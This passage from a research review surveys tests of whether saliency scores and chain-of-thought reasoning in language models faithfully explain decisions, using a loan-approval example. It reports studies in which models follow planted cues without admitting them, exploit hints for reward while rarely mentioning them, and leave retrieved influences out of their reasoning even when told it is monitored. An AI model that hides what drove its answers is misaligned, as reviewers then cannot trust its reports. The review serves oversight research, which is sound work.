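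Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful score. It must predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered that kind of change. Masking during training is meant to meet the second condition, which ordinary deletion tests usually fail. The loss of ability appears modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

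Training a model on text with gaps doesn't solve the problem of facts that work in combination. In Model A, hiding the debts lowers the decline score by 0.7 and hiding "no guarantor" lowers it by 0.6, but hiding both lowers it by only 0.8, not the 1.3 you would get by adding the two. A model trained to fill gaps may also infer a hidden word from the rest of the file, which would make the word look unimportant.

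The approach also has to be in place before the bank starts using the model. An auditor could fine-tune an existing model on damaged text, but Basu and Chakraborty object that the results would then describe the altered model, and the auditor needs to know about the one in use.

### Randomising the model instead

An older check alters the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the model learned should change. Plain gradients passed, but a popular method called Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of pixels by signed score lost all correlation with the original,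 but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the check to text. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, since Guided Backpropagation passed on specially designed images with more than one object. The check can show that a method ignores the model, but a method that passes can still give a wrong map for a particular decision.

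### Following influence through written reasoning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE to include the prompt's influence on a decision through the model's written reasoning. The simpler method used for comparison counts only the prompt's direct influence on the output being explained.

CAGE starts from any existing scoring method and works as follows:

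1. It scores each generated sentence against the prompt and all the earlier generated sentences.
2. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the output, and adds up the paths.

Suppose a model reads an address and a debt figure, writes an assessment, then writes "Decline". The address accounts for 0.7 of the influence on the assessment and the debts for 0.3. The influence on "Decline" is 0.1 from the address, 0.3 from the debts and 0.6 from the assessment. The simpler method counts only the direct 0.1 and 0.3, so it gives the address a quarter of the credit. CAGE also counts influence through the assessment, which gives the address 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52 and the debts 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. If A is the matrix of scaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹.

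Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B) and two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B). They used three datasets. In Facts, the model repeats some of the facts in a prompt. Math contains word problems with irrelevant sentences added, and MorehopQA requires several steps of reasoning over long passages.

The headline result, an average gain of 40%, is for attribution coverage on the Math problems. This measure counts how many relevant sentences receive roughly equal shares of the credit. A model might reach the answer without using those sentences equally, so coverage partly measures whether the explanation matches what a person would expect.

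The deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE beat the simpler method in every comparison, by an average of 16% on Math and 11% for the two 8B models on MorehopQA and Facts. That consistency is impressive, but a prompt full of end-of-text markers is open to the same objection as a text with words deleted.

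The second step of CAGE drops negative scores, so in a loan file it could also remove facts that counted against refusal. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph.

### Closed models and answers from memory

Many of the most capable models are available only through a paid service that returns text, without gradients or activations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these models. The researchers collect prompts and responses from the closed model and use them to train a small network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. That network then guides the training of a second one, which picks out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response.

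Training the new method requires about 20,000 queries to the closed model, but explaining a new response requires none. A version of LIME adapted to closed models needs up to 1,000 queries for each prompt. At that maximum, the new method uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts.

Some independent evidence supports scoring sentences instead of words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how different models respond to the same deletions, to examine whether open models can substitute for closed ones. Median agreement between models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

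Rezaee and colleagues tested their method by having models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model again, once with only the selected facts and once with those facts removed. Another model judged whether each new biography still supported the chosen sentence.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Support with only the selected facts | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| Support with the selected facts removed | 0.512 | 0.572 |
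| Difference | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Difference for adapted LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Difference for the model's own choice of facts | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Difference for random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The method did much better than random selection and slightly worse than LIME, which takes more compute. It also beat Llama's own account of which facts mattered, but not Gemma's. Some of these differences may reflect how many facts each method selected, the problem Huang and Chan identified.

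Support stayed above 0.5 even without the selected facts. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model can write a plausible biography from what it learned in training. The same thing could happen in a hospital if a prompt gives the maximum dose of a common drug and the model also learned that dose in training. Deleting the sentence that gives the dose leaves the answer unchanged, whether the model originally used that sentence or its memory.

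*From Plausible to Actionable* explains why this weakens the test. Evaluators usually take an unchanged answer as evidence that the highlight was unfaithful, but the model may have used the highlighted sentence when it was present and a second source when it was deleted. Deletion shows only whether the sentence was necessary for the answer. The test should therefore be more informative for facts the model couldn't have memorised, such as an applicant's income, than for general medical or legal knowledge.

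### Strength and direction

Researchers can also score a model's internal features and then test the scores by changing those features directly, without altering the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They trained simple classifiers on those features to predict whether a film review was positive, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's prediction.

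The study measured real effects by increasing each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. It then checked whether features with high SHAP scores had large effects and whether the scores showed the direction of the effects.

| Rank correlation with measured effects | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
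| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP identified influential features modestly well, but its correlations with direction were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The linear classifier's own weights showed the opposite pattern. SHAP's failure on direction fits the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

These SHAP scores were averages over many reviews. Scores for individual reviews did better on direction but were still weak, with a correlation of 0.144 for the linear classifier against −0.311 for the averages, counting only features active in the review. For the small neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between scoring methods therefore doesn't confirm that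 they are right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP distinguished the affected features from others fairly well when they added a clause expressing an opinion, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's only opinion word, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

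The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and some of its positive results did not replicate with different samples of features. SHAP explained the added classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, so differences between the classifiers and GPT-2 may explain part of the mismatch. An auditor who relies on a similar classifier to explain a loan model would have the same problem.

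## Tests of whether written reasoning names the real cause

Saliency scores apply to the words a model reads, but most people who check a decision read the model's chain of thought instead. To test whether a chain names the real cause of an answer, researchers need a case where they already know a cause. In a hint test, they create such a case by adding a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer.

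### The hint test step by step

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours another answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue favours.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the cue.

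Instead of exam questions, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the cue was an added sentence saying that an expert disagreed.

Suppose an auditor tries this on 120 loan files that a model approves. The auditor adds "A senior colleague would decline this one" to each file and runs the model again. The model now declines 30 of them, and 9 of the 30 chains of thought mention the colleague, so the admission rate is 30%. The other 21 give different reasons, even though the colleague's opinion caused those refusals too.

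To find how many files have a misleading chain, the auditor multiplies the share of files in which the model followed the cue by the share of those chains that didn't admit it. Here that gives 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5%, or 21 of the 120 files. The admission rate alone doesn't measure this. A second model might follow the cue in only two files and mention it in neither. Its admission rate would be zero, but it would produce only two misleading chains.

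Some of the 30 decisions might also have changed without the cue, because the software usually picks tokens at random. Young limited this problem by having the software pick the most likely token each time.

If chains rarely mention a cue that influenced the answer, that is evidence that they leave out real causes. Frequent mentions are weaker evidence of faithfulness because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a chain can mention the cue and still omit other causes or include steps that had no effect.

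### Results up to 2025

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the prompts arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

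Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In a different hint test, Chua and Evans measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Training for reasoning therefore seems to help, but not all such training does. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its chains mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

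### Has admission risen?

Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download on 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched its answer to the one favoured by a written cue. The chain of thought contained an acknowledgement of the cue in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures are far higher than 25% and 39%, but much of the difference probably comes from changes in the test. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study. Young suggests three reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the new definition of acknowledgement was broader.

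Comparisons within Young's study are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did better than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%). Admission has probably risen in these two families, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general trend, and the study doesn't include closed models such as Claude. Model size explained very little of the variation between models (R² = 0.07).

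The results also depend on how researchers decide whether a chain acknowledges the cue. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the cue to reach its answer. In the other, software searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to three other models.

| Cue | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
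| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cues | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second. Presumably, many chains of thought mention the professor but then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as an honest account depends on the definition, so a single admission rate means little unless the researchers also report how they scored it.

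Reasoning models write their thinking separately from the final answer, so the person checking a decision may never see an admission made in the thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that the answer is a summary that leaves out most of the thinking. In either case, a loan officer who reads only the answer would miss the hint more often than not.

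### Cues in emails and records

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic influence than planted exam answers, the user's own preferences. In one scenario, a model advises on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and the prompt contains signs of the user's politics. These signs appear either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. They are either a plain summary of the preference or raw emails, notes or browsing history that imply it.

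The test covered 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. It was stricter than most hint tests because a chain of thought had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention that preference.

All 15 models met this standard less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. Lower comprehension of the raw material may explain part of the difference between raw material and summary, but comprehension doesn't explain the gap between message and tool, because the wording was identical in both.

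Bank and hospital systems often fetch records with tools, so a hint test that puts the cue in the user's message would probably overstate how often their chain of thought discloses the influence of a retrieved document.

Readers also can't count on noticing that something is wrong with the reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the chains of thought a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. With statements about the source of the answer removed, these chains were 96% as similar to each other as chains that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, though two of the others changed their answers too rarely for a firm result.

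### Cutting the chain short

A chain of thought can also fail by having no effect on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer each time, and compared it with the answer from the full chain. If the answer is fixed before the model writes any reasoning, the chain can't have caused it.

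The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

In the table, the last two columns show the average share of answers that changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

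| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra questions, the full chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On easy science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, because the model could already answer them correctly without it. The results on logic questions show that a chain can affect the answer without improving accuracy much.

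Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. This may be because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning. A bank that buys a better model could therefore get written reasoning that has less to do with the model's decisions.

### Inserting errors into easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at the role of difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from the changed step.

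Suppose the loan model's chain of thought puts debts at 45% of income, and a researcher changes this to 25%. The model may ignore the error and decline the loan anyway. It may correct the figure by writing that 1,800 is 45% of 4,000. Or it may use the 25% figure and approve the loan. The written step clearly controls the decision only in the last case.

The table gives the share of errors that each model carried through to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

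| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the chain of thought constrained the answer more on questions that were harder for the model. The DeepSeek model, which was trained for reasoning, carried far fewer errors through to its answers and followed this pattern less closely.

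The first comparison was flawed because the maths questions received wrong numbers and the others received wrong statements. Jia and Mu therefore put wrong statements into the school maths, and Gemma carried through only 6.5% of them. When they put wrong numbers into hard arithmetic, Gemma carried through 64.5%. In their statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

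That last figure understates how much the type of error matters. On the hard arithmetic, wrong statements carried through only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than wrong numbers. Some of the inserted statements also just confidently asserted a wrong answer, and a model that accepts one may be following the text rather than depending on its own reasoning. This could help explain why Gemma carried through 53.7% of errors on a set of questions about global facts, which mostly require memory.

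The automatic scoring also overstated how many errors got through in the hardest category, BIG-Bench Hard. It gave 44%, while human annotators found 24% in a random sample. The human annotations ranked the categories in the same order, with 15% for the exam questions and none for school maths. The largest uncertainty is probably whether the results hold for larger models, since all three models tested have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

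Editing the text can exaggerate the effect of a step, because a model may follow an altered sentence even if it would have used another internal route on its own. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with a more direct intervention. The models in the study followed two to six links between invented words, such as "the r of X is Y". The researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. They then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new result implied.

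With Qwen3-4B, it did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% for text editing. The gap was 20 points on the shortest problems and 7 on the longest, so text editing exaggerated the chain's influence most on easy problems. That strengthens the case for doubting chains on easy questions. But the direct method gave Qwen3-4B roughly the same score at every length. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six, so its chains mattered less as the problems got longer, the opposite of Jia and Mu's pattern. Difficulty affects whether a chain controls the answer, but the direction may depend on the task and on whether the model can handle it. Step importance, which scores each step's effect separately, gives a more detailed picture.

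### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the chain must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They argue that chains often fail because a transformer makes many calculations in parallel and can reach the same answer by several routes, while a chain describes only one sequence. They conclude that a chain isn't enough to explain a decision without further testing, but they still consider chains useful for communication and monitoring.

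Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short description of a large computation has to leave things out. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful. Other tests labelled many of the same chains faithful, for example because the model's answer changed when the researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots.

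They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the cue:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled chains that followed the cue, c is the number that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the cue shapes the reasoning even when a chain doesn't mention it.

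This evidence is weak because the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the cue rises with k whenever any chain mentions it. If 13 of 128 chains do, the formula gives 10% for one chain, which is all a person reviewing a loan normally gets, and about 84% for 16. The curves stayed nearly flat for cues hidden in metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava consider this evidence against a random process, but very low underlying rates would also produce flat curves.

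Zaman and Srivastava's causal experiment is more convincing. It separates the cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. In an invented example, a model gives "decline" a probability of 0.10 with the original file and chain. Adding the cue but keeping the original chain raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the cue but using the chain the model wrote when the cue was present gives 0.50, so the effect through the chain is 0.40. When the cue was a professor's opinion, they found effects through the chain in all three models, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. So these chains affected the answers rather than only justifying them afterward.

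However, this may be the worst case for someone checking a decision, and calling the chain incomplete instead of unfaithful doesn't make it safer to rely on. If an applicant's address leads to a harsher written assessment and then a refusal, the chain helped cause the refusal but omits the address's influence, which is what the reviewer most needs to know.

Another objection is that planted hints are unnatural, which is a good reason to distrust the exact rates as a guide to ordinary use. Admission varies widely between types of cue, so how often chains admit using a professor's opinion doesn't show how often they would disclose the influence of an address. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That doesn't make it safe to assume that ordinary chains are complete. With the more realistic cues in Gema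 and colleagues' test, some chains still didn't state the decision to follow the user's preference, especially when the preference came through a tool. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful chains without planting any cue.

### Routine cases

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without one, so the written steps must carry part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also note that some models improve when they can write meaningless filler tokens, so a model may need the extra computation but not the words. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit in their model.

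The argument from necessity is weak for the loan in the running example. Comparing 45% with a 40% limit and checking for a guarantor is easy, and a capable model could probably decide correctly without writing anything. Diagnosing a common infection with textbook symptoms is similarly easy. The truncation results and Jia and Mu's results both suggest that the answer in such cases would often stay the same whatever the chain contained. The bank can check by asking the model for decisions with and without the chain. If they nearly always match, the argument from necessity gives no reason to think that the chain explains them.

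A decision is more likely to depend on the written chain of reasoning when it requires several inferences, such as a diagnosis from conflicting test results or a loan to a company with complicated accounts. If cutting the chain short changes such a decision, the reviewer has good reason to examine each step, because an error in one could cause a wrong decision. The reviewer would still not know whether something outside the chain had influenced which steps the model wrote.

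## Measurements of which written steps change the answer

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences, and a reviewer with limited time needs to know which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this as step importance, which is how much one written step changes the probability of the final answer:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the answer it originally gave. Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added. The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model write 50 continuations from each point and counting how many ended in the original answer.

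Suppose we sample 50 continuations of the loan model's reasoning from just before it writes "There is no guarantor", and 30 end in "Decline". Of 50 sampled from just after that sentence, 48 end in "Decline". The step's importance is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36.

Steps that read alike can differ greatly in importance. In one competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again. This had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

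A step can have an importance of zero even when the answer depends on it. If the loan model always works out that 1,800 is 45% of 4,000, that step appears in every continuation, and the probability of "Decline" is the same before and after it. Yet changing the figure to 25% might reverse the decision. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logic problem and accept that such steps score zero. Their measure finds the points where the outcome was still open, while inserting an error, as Jia and Mu did, tests whether the answer depends on a step's content.

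### How often a step matters

The main experiment tested three small Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to a hard American competition (AIME). Each model answered every problem 10 times with its "thinking" mode off. That mode produces much longer reasoning, and the smallest model also ran with it on for three of the benchmarks.

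Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate. In the worst case, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 390 continuations from each point. The researchers therefore looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them pool the continuations on either side. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 0.1.

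Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps met this standard, and the share was even smaller with thinking on. The steps that mattered usually had a large effect, with a median change of about 0.31. The 2% is approximate because the method discards changes it can't attribute to one step and sometimes attributes a gradual change to a single step.

Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, more often than responses to the easier benchmarks. On easy problems, the right answer was usually likely from the start. The share of responses in which it stayed likely throughout rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, and from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on in the smallest model. Du and colleagues conclude that better models have effectively solved more problems before they start writing. This goes a little too far, because the continuations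 include all the reasoning still to come, and a model can be almost certain to reach the right answer but still need to write out that reasoning to get there.

Wrong answers, by contrast, were rarely fixed from the start (1–3% of them without thinking and 12% with it). Without thinking, about half of the wrong answers became likely mainly through one sudden step, and the type of step that most often mattered was the one stating the final answer. If the same holds for loan files, a reviewer in a hurry should first check that the stated decision follows from the reasoning just before it.

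Step importance can also show something that a hint test misses. The researchers gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 of the online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Adding the expert's opinion raised agreement with that opinion from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A chain that mentions the expert would pass the hint test, but in most of these responses no written step, including any that mentioned the expert, had a measurable effect on the answer.

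### Guessing importance from the text

A reviewer normally has only the text of the chain. To test how well a step's importance can be judged from that text, Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models to rate the importance of each step, then trained versions of the same models on measured importance. They scored how well each judge ranked the important steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy.

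The best untrained judge scored six to nine times below that ceiling. Training helped, but mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of trained judges | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Consequential steps among the 0.5% that judges ranked highest | 55–72% | 8–29% |

Some of the judges' success on wrong answers may come from simply picking the step that states the answer, which is often consequential. When the answer was right, the text gave little indication of which steps had produced it. The judges were all language models, so a human expert might do better, but the two self-checks in the geometry problem suggest that doing so would be hard.

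### Where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after every sentence, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and made the model answer immediately. They recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most.

The commitment boundary can give a different result from step importance. Before the loan model calculates the debt ratio, nearly all its continuations may already end in "Decline", so the calculation has almost no step importance. But if the model had to answer before calculating, its answer might only be a guess, and the calculation would then be the commitment boundary.

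The study covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. To keep only chains that clearly affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues dropped cases in which the model was right without any reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

Answers tended to settle abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The Gemma model often settled after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The point at which the answer settled depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect of difficulty in the Qwen3 experiments, because Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that needed no reasoning.

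The text after the boundary often looks like careful checking, with hedges and rechecks of the answer. To test whether this text affected the answer, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5 and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
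|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours the later text somewhat, because the model could still read the intact reasoning up to the boundary when only the later text was altered. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That is slightly too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Still, a paragraph in which a model double-checks its diagnosis is weak evidence that the check could have changed the diagnosis.

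The text before a model settles on an answer is more informative. Models sometimes favoured a different answer there with fairly high confidence and then abandoned it. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b chains with at least one such guess were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306). Different chains for the same problem usually passed through many of the same guesses, which suggests that the guesses were real alternatives. A doctor would probably want to know about a diagnosis that the model had favoured and dropped.

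Cutting a chain at every sentence takes a lot of computation, so Scalena and colleagues trained small networks called probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations. On mathematics problems like those in the training data, the probe signalled the final answer at the boundary or within the next two sentences in 98% of Qwen chains, 92% of gpt-oss chains and 62% of Gemma chains. On most of the other tasks, the rates ranged from 69% to 99%.

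Developers could use such a probe to stop the reasoning early and save money. Stopping early lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles from 97% to 86%, and in some tests the probe fired before the boundary in about a fifth of chains. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a small share of premature stops may be unacceptable in medicine or law. The probe could instead show reviewers the point in a chain after which the text deserves less weight, but the researchers did not test this with readers.

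### Removing one sentence at a time

Both of these methods need a model that can continue from a partly written chain, and the probe also needs the model's activations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a cheaper test that works on closed models and costs $1–2 per model and task. They delete one sentence of the reasoning and ask the model for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that are enough, together with the question, for the model to give the original answer.

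They tested 16 models on up to six tasks: sentiment in film reviews, school mathematics, news topics, medical exam questions, common sense and school science. By comparing necessity with the gain in accuracy from reasoning, they distinguished three modes:

| Mode | Accuracy gain above 20 points? | Necessity above 20%? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Yes | Yes | MiniMax-M2.5 on film reviews (+69 points, 37%) |
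| Scaffolding | Yes | No | Kimi-K2.5 on school mathematics (+94 points, 1%) |
| Decoration | No | No | DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews (−1 point, 11%) |

On the medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 93% of the time, and removing a sentence changed its answer in 1.7% of cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 89% and 4.0%.

Low necessity is weaker evidence than it seems that the written steps are decorative. When a step is removed, the model may work it out again and reach the same answer, just as it may reach an answer another way when researchers delete words from a prompt. Basu and Chakraborty reply that this is implausible for GPT-5.4, because its necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero if either one leads to the answer.

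Some of the high figures are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty's main example of genuine reasoning is OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on film reviews. The model could still read each review, and even a coin toss between positive and negative would recover the original answer half the time, so 1.6% suggests that the software often failed to get a usable answer. A similar fault had already affected the study. Claude's necessity on news topics fell from 73% to 3.5% when Basu and Chakraborty corrected how their software read the answers.

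The accuracy gains have a similar problem. Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of film reviews right when asked to answer directly, and MiniMax-M2.5 got 0–1% in follow-up tests with three prompt formats. Guessing would get about half right, so the models were probably not giving answers in a form the software could use. Basu and Chakraborty instead take the low scores as proof that the models can't answer without reasoning.

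High necessity can also mean that a model's answers are unstable. Nemotron-Ultra's medical results had a necessity of 73%, a sufficiency of 24% and an accuracy of 26%. These are close to the 75%, 25% and 25% that picking at random would give if each question had four options.

The three modes are a useful way to think about what a chain might be doing, but these measurements don't reliably sort models into them. They also don't establish Basu and Chakraborty's claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes chains genuine.

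In a more useful controlled experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear signal or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. For three models whose chains of thought looked decorative, necessity was 3–18% with one signal and 28–35% with conflicting signals. This fits the view that a chain of thought matters more when a patient's test results conflict.

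### Circuit tracing

None of these tests shows how the network gets from one step to the next. Anthropic researchers try to follow part of that calculation with a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

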